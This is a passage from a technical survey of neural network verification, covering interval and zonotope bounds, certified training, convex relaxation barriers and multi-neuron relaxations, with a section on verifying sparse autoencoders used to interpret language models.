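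They also derive a remainder that needs no sampling, and point out that the sampled remainder is at most 1.33% as large on a small four-layer transformer. They take this as evidence that the sampled remainder is safe. But a safe remainder has to be larger than the true error, and being far smaller than a proven upper limit doesn't show that it is. Switching to the proven remainder would make this term at least 75 times larger. The first-layer attention results don't use a sampled remainder, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

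The input sets are also very small. According to Zhang and colleagues' calibration, an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest single-token swap, so the set contains no sentence other than the original.

### Checking the stand-ins that interpretability researchers use

A verifier can also examine one layer of a language model at a time, as Ladner and Althoff (2026) do in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* to check tools for interpreting these models. The neurons in a model's feed-forward layers respond to many unrelated things, so researchers train a stand-in network whose hidden neurons, called features, are mostly inactive and easier to label. The stand-in can be a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the vector that passes between layers, or a transcoder, which imitates a feed-forward layer. If the stand-in computes something different from the model,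 its labels may be misleading.

For a set of vectors H at one layer, Ladner and Althoff look for the smallest δ they can prove such that

‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every h in H,

where SAE is the autoencoder. For a transcoder, the feed-forward layer's output takes the place of h. Attacks give a lower limit on the true δ, and a zonotope verifier gives an upper limit. The verifier bounds the difference between the two networks directly, so their linear parts cancel wherever they agree.

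The stand-in autoencoders for GPT-2 have 24,576 features, while the model's vectors have only 768 entries. A zonotope over all the features would be huge, so Ladner and Althoff avoid building it. When H is a box, interval arithmetic gives exact preactivation bounds for every feature, and these determine each feature's linear approximation. The program then multiplies the encoder, the slopes and the decoder into one 768 × 768 matrix, which reduces time and memory by a factor of about 32.

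How tight the result is depends on the activation function in the stand-in:

- GPT-2's stand-ins use ReLU, and their bounds were the tightest.
- Those for Google's Gemma models use JumpReLU, which outputs 0 up to a threshold and then jumps to the input value. A zonotope has to cover the jump, and the bounds were looser.
- Those for Llama 3.2 1B use TopK, which keeps only the 32 largest features. The verifier sorts features into those it always keeps, those it never keeps and those it can't decide, and bounds the undecided ones by their largest possible contributions.

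The Llama autoencoder has 131,072 features. When one word changed to a synonym, 5,336 of them were undecided at layer 1, and the median limits on δ were 0.055 from attacks and 0.225 from the verifier. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, nearly all the features were undecided, and the median limits were 0.187 from attacks and 1.935 from the verifier.

On GPT-2, δ grew in later layers. Both limits rose, so the verifier's looseness can't be the only cause. Ladner and Althoff then retrained the layer-6 autoencoder with a loss that includes the size of the zonotope. This lowered the verified δ by about 90%, and the average number of active features on an unchanged sentence fell from 74 to 14.

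The remaining bound is still large, with a median of about 50, although the vectors in a typical input box differ from the centre by at most 0.69 in any entry. Training also made the results worse for small boxes. The median verified δ rose from 11 to 30 for boxes of radius 0.01, while it fell from 320 to 95 for radius 0.1. Of the 20 most active features on the original sentence, the verifier could prove for only two or three that they stay among the top 20 throughout the box. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, whose predicted next token changed in 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases.

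These guarantees apply to one layer at a time because the researchers estimate each layer's inputs from samples. They run GPT-2 on a sample of paraphrases, record the vectors that reach each layer, and enclose them in a box. A paraphrase outside the sample could produce a vector outside the box. Propagating the original input set through all the earlier layers would avoid this problem, but the resulting sets are usually too large to prove anything useful.

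Ladner and Althoff propose to connect the layers instead. If the verified output set of each block lies inside the input box of the next, the separate proofs combine into one for the whole model. The boxes they can currently verify are too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2. Larger boxes would loosen the bounds again, so they expect developers will also have to retrain parts of the language model.

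## Finding out why a bound is loose

When a verifier returns "unknown", either the property is false or the bound is too loose. Bounds are usually loose because intervals do not record how neurons vary together, and because the lower and upper lines at an unstable neuron enclose points that are not on the true function. These two errors reinforce each other, since wider preactivation bounds make more neurons unstable and widen the gap between the lines at each one.

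A neuron whose true preactivation range is [0.2, 2] is always active, so it needs no relaxation. If errors in earlier layers add 0.4 at each end, the computed range [l, u] is [−0.2, 2.4] and the verifier has to treat the neuron as unstable. The gap between the chord and ReLU at zero is then −ul/(u − l) = 0.18. If the earlier errors are three times as large, adding 1.2 at each end, the range is [−1, 3.2] and the gap is 0.76, roughly four times as large.

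### Too large a set, or too weak a line

Chiu and colleagues divide the loss of precision at each ReLU layer into two parts, geometric and functional. The verifier replaces the true set of preactivations with a simpler set that contains it, and the extra points cause geometric loss. It then bounds a weighted sum of the ReLUs by a linear function over the simpler set. Functional loss occurs when this linear bound is looser than it needs to be over that set.

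Examples A and B each show one kind of loss. In Example A, changing one of CROWN's slopes from 1 to 0.5 raises the lower bound from 0 to the exact value, 0.75, without changing any preactivation bound, so the loss was functional.

In Example B, the preactivations z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ always satisfy |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2, so they fill a diamond with half the area of the box [−2, 2] × [−2, 2]. Any linear upper bound that holds on the whole box must cover the corner (2, 2), where the ReLUs add up to 4, and no such bound proves a maximum below 3. The bound is loose because the box contains points the preactivations can't reach, and only a smaller set can fix that. On the diamond, 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 1 is a valid upper bound. (The sum of the ReLUs is convex, so checking the diamond's four corners is enough.) In terms of the inputs, this bound is x₁ + 1, which has the exact maximum of 2.

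Once α-CROWN has found the best slopes, the loss that remains at a single layer comes from the shape of the set used to enclose the layer's inputs. This loss can be large for Euclidean balls, because the corners of the enclosing box in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. Chiu and colleagues measured the effects of the slopes and the set by modifying SDP-CROWN, a verifier designed for Euclidean balls. Choosing the slopes freely tightened the bounds, and using a more accurate set tightened them further. The changes made little difference on networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants, because the simpler set was already nearly tight.

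### Growth with width and depth

A Hadamard matrix has entries of 1 and −1 and orthogonal rows. Dividing an n × n Hadamard matrix by √n gives a matrix that preserves Euclidean length. If every input has radius r, interval propagation through this matrix gives every output a radius of n × r/√n = √n × r, which is 32r for a width of 1,024.

After one layer this radius is correct, since each output can reach it for some input. The error appears at the second layer. For the standard symmetric Hadamard matrices, HH is the identity, so two layers return the input unchanged and the true radius is r again. But the interval radius grows by a factor of 32 at each layer, reaching 1,024r. Example B's first layer is the 2 × 2 version of H multiplied by √2.

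Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, derive the growth factor for a ReLU network with random weights. Suppose the weights come from a distribution that is symmetric about zero, and there are no biases. A preactivation interval [l, u] is then as likely as its mirror image [−u, −l]. After ReLU, the widths of these two intervals add up to u − l, so on average ReLU halves the width. An affine layer with n inputs multiplies the average width by n times the average absolute weight, E|w|. One affine layer and one ReLU together therefore multiply it by

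(n/2) × E|w|.

Kaiming initialisation, a common starting point for training ReLU networks, draws weights from a normal distribution with variance 2/n. This gives E|w| = 2/√(πn), so each layer widens the intervals by a factor of √(n/π). For a width of 1,024, the factor is 18 per layer and about 1.9 million over five layers. On a convolutional network, Shi and colleagues measured factors from 2.93 in a layer with 27 inputs per neuron to 102 in one with 32,768.

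A standard deviation of √(2π)/n sets the factor to 1 and makes the weights 18 times smaller at a layer width of 1,024. This keeps the numbers manageable at the start of training, but it doesn't make the bounds tighter relative to the true range. Without biases, dividing a layer's weights by 18 divides both the true and computed ranges of its outputs by 18.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, therefore measure a ratio that does not depend on scale. Their propagation tightness τ is the radius of the smallest box around the true outputs, divided by the radius from interval propagation. It is 1 when intervals are exact. For a network with only affine layers,

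τ = |W_L ⋯ W₁|r / (|W_L| ⋯ |W₁|)r,

with the division applied to each output separately. Two Hadamard layers of width 1,024 have τ = 1/1,024. For two random Gaussian layers with d neurons between them, τ is about √(π/(2d)), because a sum of d terms with random signs grows like √d, while the sum of their absolute values grows like d. At d = 500 this is 0.056. With L layers at least that wide, the ratio of the expected radii is at most 0.056 raised to the power L/2, rounded down, so tightness falls exponentially with depth.

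For a ReLU network, Mao and colleagues compute τ on a box around one input, small enough that no neuron is unstable. The network is then a chain of affine layers on that box, so any looseness must come from lost correlations. On a CIFAR-10 network they had trained against attacks at ε = 2/255, the average τ was 0.001, so the intervals were about a thousand times too wide even though no ReLU had been relaxed.

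Zonotopes and linear bounds avoid this loss. They multiply signed weights together before taking absolute values, so they are exact across affine layers and stable neurons, including the two Hadamard layers. Their remaining error comes from unstable neurons. A zonotope treats the new noise term at each unstable neuron as independent. If all n neurons in a layer add terms of the same size, those terms can still add up to √n times that size in the next Hadamard layer.

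### The same function, tight or loose

Looseness depends on how a network computes its function. An earlier section clipped a value to [0, 1] by computing ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). For x in [0, 2], intervals give [0, 2] for the first term and [0, 1] for the second, so the result is [−1, 2]. The formula

1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

computes the same function, but here intervals give exactly [0, 1]. The variable appears only once, so there is no correlation to lose. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, build more complicated functions from steps of this kind. They prove that every increasing or decreasing piecewise linear function of one variable has a ReLU network on which intervals are exact.

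The 2026 verification competition includes a benchmark that uses the tool Relusplitter. According to Ladner and colleagues, Relusplitter adds unstable neurons to a network without changing the function it computes, which makes the same property harder to prove. For example, it can replace a stable neuron's output z with c + ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z), which adds two unstable neurons if c lies inside the neuron's range.

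With a suitable choice of network, even interval bounds can be nearly exact. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, prove that for any continuous function on a bounded closed region and any tolerance δ, some ReLU network approximates the function to within δ, and the network's interval bounds on every box in the region are within δ of the function's true range. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to a wider class of activation functions.

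*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves a limit that at first seems to contradict this. Suppose the output should be negative at −2 and 2 and positive at 0, and we want interval propagation to prove this for every radius below 1 around each point. The regions around neighbouring points meet at −1 and 1, so a continuous function with the right signs must be 0 at both. The paper proves that if a ReLU network has the same value at two points, interval propagation on some smaller interval strictly between them produces a range containing that value. The computed range for some interval inside (−1, 1) therefore includes 0, so the proof for the middle point fails.

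The theorems are compatible because the first one allows an error of δ. At a radius of 0.99, the function 1 − |x| stays at least 0.01 away from zero on all three regions. If a network and its interval bounds both approximate this function closely enough, the bounds prove all three signs. The impossibility result applies only when the regions can come arbitrarily close. Mirman and colleagues present it as an explanation for the low certified accuracy of trained networks, but it can't by itself explain failures at a fixed radius that leaves a gap between classes.

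The second limit applies even when there are gaps. If neighboring points are two units apart and have alternating labels, no network with one hidden layer allows intervals to prove robustness within radius α around ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points. For α = 0.5, the proof fails from nine points on, although networks with one hidden layer can classify any number of these points robustly. Proving robustness with intervals therefore requires a deeper network here than robust classification does.

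### Training for tight bounds

Certified training trains a network to have bounds tight enough to prove its robustness. Ordinary training minimises a loss at each training input, and adversarial training minimises it at the worst nearby input that an attack finds. Certified training computes a lower bound on every margin over the whole input set and uses these bounds in the loss to get an upper limit on the worst-case loss. Minimising this limit trains the network both to classify correctly and to have tight bounds. Training usually starts with ε = 0 and increases it gradually, because the bounds are too loose at first.

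Keeping interval bounds tight strongly constrains the weights. Mao and colleagues show that intervals are exact for two affine layers only if, for each input and output, the contributions along all paths between them have the same sign. If no weight is zero, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in a d × d product matrix can then be chosen freely, or 999 of 250,000 for d = 500. Networks close to meeting this condition have tight bounds but much less freedom to fit the data.

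Training can also tighten bounds by switching neurons off, since a neuron that is always off outputs exactly 0. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network trained at ε = 8/255, Shi and colleagues found that about 91% of the neurons were always off. Adding batch normalisation, which recentres and rescales the values in each layer, lowered that share to 76% and reduced the verified error from 69.9% to 65.6%.

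The next table shows how the training method affects tightness on one CIFAR-10 architecture. COLT combines adversarial training with relaxations tighter than intervals. IBP-R combines it with a weak penalty based on interval bounds. SABR propagates intervals over a small box that an attack places inside the allowed input box, while IBP uses the full allowed box. Mao and colleagues took the accuracy figures for COLT and IBP-R from earlier papers.

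| Training | ε | Standard accuracy | Tightness τ | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 81.2% | 0.001 | – |
| COLT | 2/255 | 78.4% | 0.009 | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 69.3% | 0.007 | – |
| COLT | 8/255 | 51.7% | 0.057 | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 51.4% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
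| SABR | 8/255 | 48.2% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

Tighter networks were less accurate in every case. At the small radius, IBP-R had the highest certified accuracy, although intervals were about 30 times too wide on its network. This was possible because a much stronger verifier than interval propagation produced the final proofs. At the larger radius, the two tightest networks had the highest certified accuracy.

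### Why tighter relaxations can train worse networks

*On the Paradox of Certified Training*, by Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), proves that with a perfect optimiser, a tighter relaxation trains a better network, because it certifies every network that a looser one certifies. In the paper's experiments, however, training with hBox, a relaxation strictly tighter than intervals, produced networks with lower certified robustness than training with intervals.

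They attribute this to continuity and sensitivity, two properties that affect gradient descent. Continuity means that small changes in the weights do not make the loss jump, and sensitivity is how sharply the loss reacts to such changes. Example B shows a jump. With DeepPoly's rule, adding a tiny positive bias to both neurons changes both lower slopes from 0 to 1, and the lower bound drops from 0 to almost −2, while the interval bound barely moves.

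Tighter bounds can also help training. As an earlier section described, mixing linear and interval bounds lowered the verified error compared with intervals alone. But when Shi and colleagues used batch normalisation throughout the network and a short schedule of 160 passes through the data, a version of that method had a higher verified error on CIFAR-10 (69.7%) than intervals alone (67.0%). Which method does better therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the relaxation.

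Results from Baader and colleagues in 2023 suggest that, in one dimension, solving the optimisation problem might produce better networks. Every convex piecewise linear function can be represented by some network on which DeepPoly's relaxation and the triangle relaxation are exact, which is not true of intervals. The triangle relaxation also allows exponentially more networks for the same function than DeepPoly's does. With two or more inputs, even the triangle relaxation cannot be exact on every box for any finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y). Better optimisation can't remove this limit because it comes from relaxing each neuron separately, which is a reason to relax several neurons together.

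### Wide networks in 2026

Widening a network loosens its bounds before training, but also gives certified training more freedom to find weights with tight bounds. Mao and colleagues compared standard networks with wider ones in eleven combinations of dataset, radius and training method, and the wider network had the higher certified accuracy in ten. Adding depth stopped helping sooner than adding width did. With interval training on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the training set peaked at seven layers.

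The 2026 competition includes newer models trained with MTL-IBP, which combines the loss at an attacked input with the loss from interval bounds. CNN-7 is a seven-layer convolutional network. Ladner and colleagues report results from α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per model, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column is the standard accuracy minus the certified share and the timeouts. If all the timeouts were on correctly classified images, this is roughly the share of images for which the verifier found a counterexample.

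| Dataset, ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 10.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 10.76% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 20.36% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 21.82% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 11.04% |
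| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 9.53% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is 5.8 percentage points lower than the standard network's, but its timeout rate is 7.8 points higher. The wide network may therefore be at least as robust and only harder to verify. At 8/255 the timeout rates are almost equal, so the small drop in certified accuracy probably comes from more counterexamples.

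The comparison can't show why the wide network times out more often. Its bounds may be looser, it may have more unstable neurons to split, or each bound may take longer to compute. The training settings may also differ, especially the weight on the interval loss. To separate these explanations, one would need to measure bound tightness, the number of unstable neurons and the time per subproblem on models trained the same way.

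### A diagnostic procedure

The following checks help locate the loss in a particular network.

1. Run a strong attack. If it finds a margin of zero or less, the property is false. Otherwise, subtract the verifier's lower bound from the smallest margin the attack found. The true minimum lies between the two, so the bound can't improve by more than this gap.
2. For each layer, compare the computed width of every preactivation interval with the range seen on many sampled inputs, including those from the attack. Look for the layer where the ratio rises sharply. The computed widths alone can mislead, because they also change with the scale of the weights.
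3. Count the neurons that the verifier treats as unstable, and check how many of them switch on and off in the samples. Those that switch are truly unstable. Those that never do may be stable neurons with loose bounds.
4. Replace one layer's preactivation bounds with tighter ones, from tuned slopes or linear programs, and recompute the final bound. As a quick test, use the sampled ranges instead. The result is not a proof, but it gives an estimate of how much better bounds at that layer could help.
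5. Keep all preactivation bounds fixed and tune only the slopes of the final backward pass. An improvement here points to functional loss. If tuning has little effect but splitting unstable neurons helps, the relaxation itself is the main problem.

The extension of Example A from the section on tuning illustrates the procedure. Its output is o = f(x) − ReLU(f(x) − 0.5), which is always 0.5. CROWN with untuned slopes gives a lower bound of 0, and every attack returns 0.5, so the gap is 0.5. The first layer's bounds are exact. In the second layer, the computed preactivation range is [−0.5, 2], but sampled values range from 0.25 to 2, so the neuron is active on every sample. Tuning only the final pass raises the bound to 0.15. Replacing the second layer's range with [0.25, 2], which is provable with tuned slopes, makes the neuron stable and raises the bound to 0.5.

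## Relaxing several variables together

For Example B, the triangle program gives an upper bound of 3, while the true maximum is 2. Better slopes can't close this gap, because the program relaxes each ReLU separately, as a function of its preactivation alone. To get below 3 without splitting, a program has to relax several variables together, either the outputs of several neurons or all the inputs of one neuron.

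### The single-neuron barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that most fast verifiers share this limit. They define a family of convex programs that relax each activation layer separately over a box of preactivation bounds. For ReLU networks, the triangle program is the tightest member of this family. Its bounds are always at least as tight as those from intervals, DeepZ, Fast-Lin, Neurify, DeepPoly, CROWN, and the dual methods of Wong and Kolter and of Dvijotham and colleagues.

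Example B in the previous section showed that relaxing a whole ReLU layer at once doesn't help if the only constraint on the preactivations is a box.

To measure how much the limit matters, Salman and colleagues solved the triangle program exactly. They solved two linear programs for every hidden neuron, layer by layer, to get the tightest preactivation bounds the relaxation allows, then solved one more for every margin. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a 1,000-node cluster. The networks were fully connected or convolutional, and were trained ordinarily, adversarially, or with a method based on Wong and Kolter's bound.

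The table shows some results for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies after some allowed change. Attacks give a lower bound on it, and proofs give an upper bound. The "exact solver" column comes from mixed-integer programming with a time limit of one hour per problem. It shows a range where the solver ran out of time on some images.

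| Training | ε | Attack | Exact solver | Exact triangle program | Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Wong and Kolter | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Wong and Kolter | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

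For the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.03, solving the program exactly lowered the upper limit on the error by 3.4 percentage points, but the limit was still at least 4.3 points above the true error. The limit came close to the true error only for the network trained with Wong and Kolter's bound, where the exact solution was within 0.4 points at ε = 0.3.

A second experiment, which included the convolutional networks, measured the largest ε that each method could certify on ten images per dataset. On MNIST, the smallest successful attack perturbation was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for networks with ordinary or adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was between 1.5 and 2 for all networks. Weak attacks could account for part of these gaps, but the comparison with the exact solver rules them out as the main explanation for several of the fully connected networks.

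### Two neurons in one constraint

In Example B, the two ReLU outputs h₁ and h₂ have preactivations z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, which fill only a diamond inside their box. A program can find this diamond by also bounding z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂, which both lie in [−2, 2].

It can then compute the convex hull of both neurons together:

1. Cut the diamond into four triangles according to the signs of z₁ and z₂. Both ReLUs are linear on each triangle.
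2. List the corners of the triangles along with the outputs there. This gives five points (z₁, z₂, h₁, h₂): (0, 0, 0, 0), (2, 0, 2, 0), (0, 2, 0, 2), (−2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, −2, 0, 0).
3. Find the inequalities that describe the convex hull of these points.

Four of the inequalities are the familiar lower lines, hᵢ ≥ 0 and hᵢ ≥ zᵢ. The fifth is the upper bound that the previous section gave for the diamond:

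h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 + (z₁ + z₂)/2.

It gives the exact maximum of 2. The two chords are no longer needed, because the five inequalities imply them.

The verifier kPoly, which Gagandeep Singh and others introduced in 2019, applies this idea to groups of up to k unstable neurons in the same layer and adds the resulting inequalities to a linear program. The computation grows quickly with k because a group can have 2ᵏ sign patterns and its hull lies in 2k dimensions. A layer with 100 unstable neurons has 161,700 possible groups of three, so a verifier also has to choose which groups to relax together.

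PRIMA, published in 2022, uses approximate hulls to make the approach scale better. Leaving out some of a hull's inequalities loosens the bound but keeps it sound. A related method from the same year adds general cutting planes, which are linear constraints that can link neurons in different layers. A mixed-integer solver finds these constraints during its search.

Grouping unstable neurons can't help when a layer has only one. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give the example

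max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs in [0, 1].

kPoly's relaxation reduces to the triangle here and gives an upper bound of 1.5 instead of 1. The looseness comes from the link between the ReLU and x₂, which the preactivation x₁ − x₂ alone does not reveal.

### One neuron over all its inputs

The alternative is to relax a single neuron as a function of its whole input vector. Ross Anderson and others derived a mixed-integer formulation in 2018 whose linear relaxation does this with one extra variable per neuron. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues removed the extra variable and described the convex hull directly in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020).

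Consider y = ReLU(w·x + b) for x in a box. For each input xᵢ with a nonzero weight, let pᵢ be the end of its interval that makes wᵢxᵢ smallest, and let qᵢ be the other end. For a set I of inputs, let s(I) be the preactivation when the inputs in I are at pᵢ and the rest are at qᵢ. If s(I) ≥ 0, but moving one more input j to pⱼ makes the preactivation negative, then

y ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − pᵢ) + s(I)(xⱼ − pⱼ)/(qⱼ − pⱼ),

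where the sum runs over the inputs in I. These upper bounds, together with y ≥ 0, y ≥ w·x + b and the box limits, describe the convex hull of an unstable neuron exactly.

The first neuron of Example B has p = (−1, −1) and q = (1, 1). With I containing only one of the inputs, s(I) = 0, and moving the other one to −1 lowers the preactivation to −2. This gives two bounds, h₁ ≤ 1 + x₁ and h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂. The old chord is their average, so it can never be tighter than the smaller of the two. For the second neuron, the bounds are h₂ ≤ 1 + x₁ and h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Combining the ones that contain x₂ gives

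h₁ + h₂ ≤ (1 + x₂) + (1 − x₂) = 2.

Neither of these constraints mentions both neurons. The improvement comes from the shared input x₂, which cancels.

The number of inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and a neuron with 20 inputs can have up to 1,847,560. A program doesn't need to list them all because it can quickly find the one that a given point violates most. It calculates how far each input is from pᵢ towards qᵢ, as a fraction of the interval, and sorts the inputs from the smallest fraction to the largest. It adds inputs to I in that order until the next one would make s(I) negative, and that input becomes j. At (1, 0) in Example B, the fractions for the first neuron are 1 and 0.5, so x₂ enters I first and the program finds h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also give a linear-time version that avoids the full sort.

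They use this search in two verifiers. OptC2V solves the triangle program, adds the most violated inequality for each earlier neuron, and solves it again, for three rounds per bound. FastC2V needs no linear programming solver. It first runs DeepPoly's backward pass, which also identifies the worst input. A forward pass then computes the neuron values that the linear bounds allow at that input. If one of these values violates a new inequality, FastC2V uses that inequality as the neuron's upper line and repeats the backward pass. In Example B, starting from the worst input (1, 0), one such update lowers the bound from 3 to 2.

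The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method proved robust on five of the seven networks tested. The figures for kPoly come from its original paper. The last row gives the number of correctly classified images for which a gradient attack found no adversarial example.

| Method | MNIST 6 × 100, ε = 0.026 | MNIST 9 × 200, ε = 0.015 | MNIST small conv., ε = 0.12 | MNIST large conv., ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10 small conv., ε = 2/255 |
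|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 | 259 | 162 | 652 | 359 |
| FastC2V | 279 | 392 | 274 | 691 | 390 |
| Triangle program | 201 | 307 | 242 | 743 | 373 |
| OptC2V | 429 | 528 | 436 | 771 | 398 |
| kPoly | 441 | 506 | 347 | 736 | 399 |
| Unbroken by attack | 842 | 911 | 746 | 831 | 482 |

FastC2V beat the triangle program on six of the seven networks, although it uses only one upper and one lower line per neuron. On the 9 × 200 network, FastC2V took 57 seconds per image, compared with 6 for DeepPoly, 2,825 for the triangle program and 3,451 for OptC2V. OptC2V proved more images than kPoly on five networks and slightly fewer on two. kPoly's reported average times range from 40 seconds to 8 minutes per image, but they were measured on different hardware.

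kPoly relates neurons in the same layer, while OptC2V relates a neuron to its inputs. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues suggest combining the two. There is room for improvement, because each method left about half of the unbroken images unproved on the 6 × 100 network.

### Active sets

Linear programming solvers make these constraints slow to use on larger networks. De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, work with multipliers instead, as in the dual methods for the triangle program. In Example B, giving both constraints a multiplier of 1 turns the objective into

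h₁ + h₂ + (1 + x₂ − h₁) + (1 − x₂ − h₂) = 2.

Every variable cancels, and the bound is exact. In general, each of the exponentially many constraints has its own multiplier, but most multipliers can stay at zero.

Their solver, Active Set, stores only a few of them. It begins with 500 steps on the multipliers of the triangle program. It then finds the most violated new constraint for each neuron, adds its multiplier to the set, and continues taking gradient steps on the larger set. In the main experiment, it added two constraints per neuron every 450 steps, to a maximum of seven. Each step has a closed-form solution that a GPU can compute in parallel, and the solver can stop at any point with a valid bound.

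Memory grows with the number of stored constraints. A second solver, Saddle Point, instead stores only certain sums of the multipliers, so its memory use stays linear in the size of the network. This requires limiting how large the multipliers can become, which may loosen the final bound.

De Palma and colleagues compared the solvers with Gurobi on a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training and ε = 5/255. Gurobi added one new constraint per neuron. Active Set produced tighter bounds on average in about a twentieth of the time, and it still outperformed Gurobi when both ran on a CPU. The test measured upper bounds on margins, so it doesn't show how many more images the method could prove robust.

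They also warn that a verifier should keep the triangle constraints when it adds the new inequalities. The new inequalities use the box around a neuron's inputs, but backward passes may have produced tighter preactivation bounds than that box implies. Without those bounds, Anderson's formulation can be looser than the triangle program.

Tighter bounds are not always worth the extra computation inside branch-and-bound. De Palma and colleagues estimate the benefit from the average improvement per split. Suppose the lower bound is −1.2 and each split raises it by 0.1. The search needs about 12 more levels to reach zero, or 2¹³ − 1 = 8,191 subproblems. If a tighter method raises the starting bound to −0.9, nine levels and 1,023 subproblems are enough. The tighter method is worth using if it takes less than about eight times as long per subproblem.

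### Functions with exact relaxations

Whether training could produce networks on which these relaxations are exact depends partly on whether such networks exist. Baader and colleagues ask which functions can be represented by at least one ReLU network whose computed bounds are exact on every input box. Every continuous piecewise linear function of one variable has such a network with one hidden layer, if the bounds are computed by relaxing all the neurons in a layer jointly.

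Even with two inputs, no finite ReLU network that computes max(x₁, x₂) gets exact bounds from the triangle relaxation on every box. The proof looks at small boxes around a point where x₁ = x₂. A finite network has finitely many kinks, so the point and box can be chosen so that every ReLU either stays in one state or switches exactly where x₁ = x₂. Baader and colleagues show that such a network can then be simplified to x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) without loosening its triangle bounds. On the unit square, the triangle relaxation gives this formula an upper bound of 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. The error is just as large relative to the box's width on arbitrarily small boxes.

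Relaxing the neuron over its input vector removes the problem for the maximum of two inputs. Mao and colleagues obtain the constraint ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂ on the unit square, so the output is at most x₂ + (1 − x₂) = 1. They extend this to the maximum of any number of inputs in [0, 1] by taking maxima one after another.

### The universal barrier

Joint relaxations have a limit too. Mao and colleagues consider the strongest possible layer-by-layer method, which computes the exact convex hull of each layer's graph over that layer's convex input set, however many neurons the layer has. They prove that for any input polytope containing more than one point and any error threshold, the method's error exceeds the threshold on some ReLU network.

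Example A illustrates the reason. As x goes from −1 to 1, its two ReLU outputs follow a bent path from (0, 1.5) through (0, 0.75) and (1.5, 0) to (2.5, 0). Any convex set containing the path also contains the midpoint of its ends, (1.25, 0.75), which the network never reaches. Suppose further layers compute

|h₁ − 1.25| + |h₂ − 0.75|,

using two ReLUs for each absolute value. The true minimum is 0.625, at x = 0.375, but the relaxation gives 0 because it includes the midpoint. Constraints from later layers can't remove that point, since they have to allow every value in the set they receive. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 makes the error 625.

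A method could relax several consecutive layers together. Relaxing all the layers at once would be exact, but is equivalent to solving the original problem. Mao and colleagues prove that relaxing any fixed fraction of the layers below 100% is not enough for exactness. Their construction takes a network like the one above and inserts layers that copy their input between its two halves. With enough of these layers, no group of layers relaxed together includes layers from both halves. They call this limit the universal convex barrier and extend it to sigmoid and tanh networks.

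### Adding neurons or splitting the input

One way to restore exact bounds is to change the network without changing its function. If the output y has an exact minimum m and maximum n over the input set, Mao and colleagues append

m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n).

This leaves every real output unchanged. The difference between the two ReLUs lies between 0 and n − m. A joint relaxation preserves that linear constraint, so the final range is exactly [m, n] even if the bounds on y are loose.

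Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a practical algorithm, because building the extra layer requires the answer. It also shows little about the advantage of joint relaxations, because the nested clipping formula from the previous section, adapted to the range [m, n], achieves the same with plain intervals. They contrast their theorem with the impossibility result for max(x₁, x₂), but that result concerns a single network that must have exact bounds on every box, while the clipping layer works for one chosen input set.

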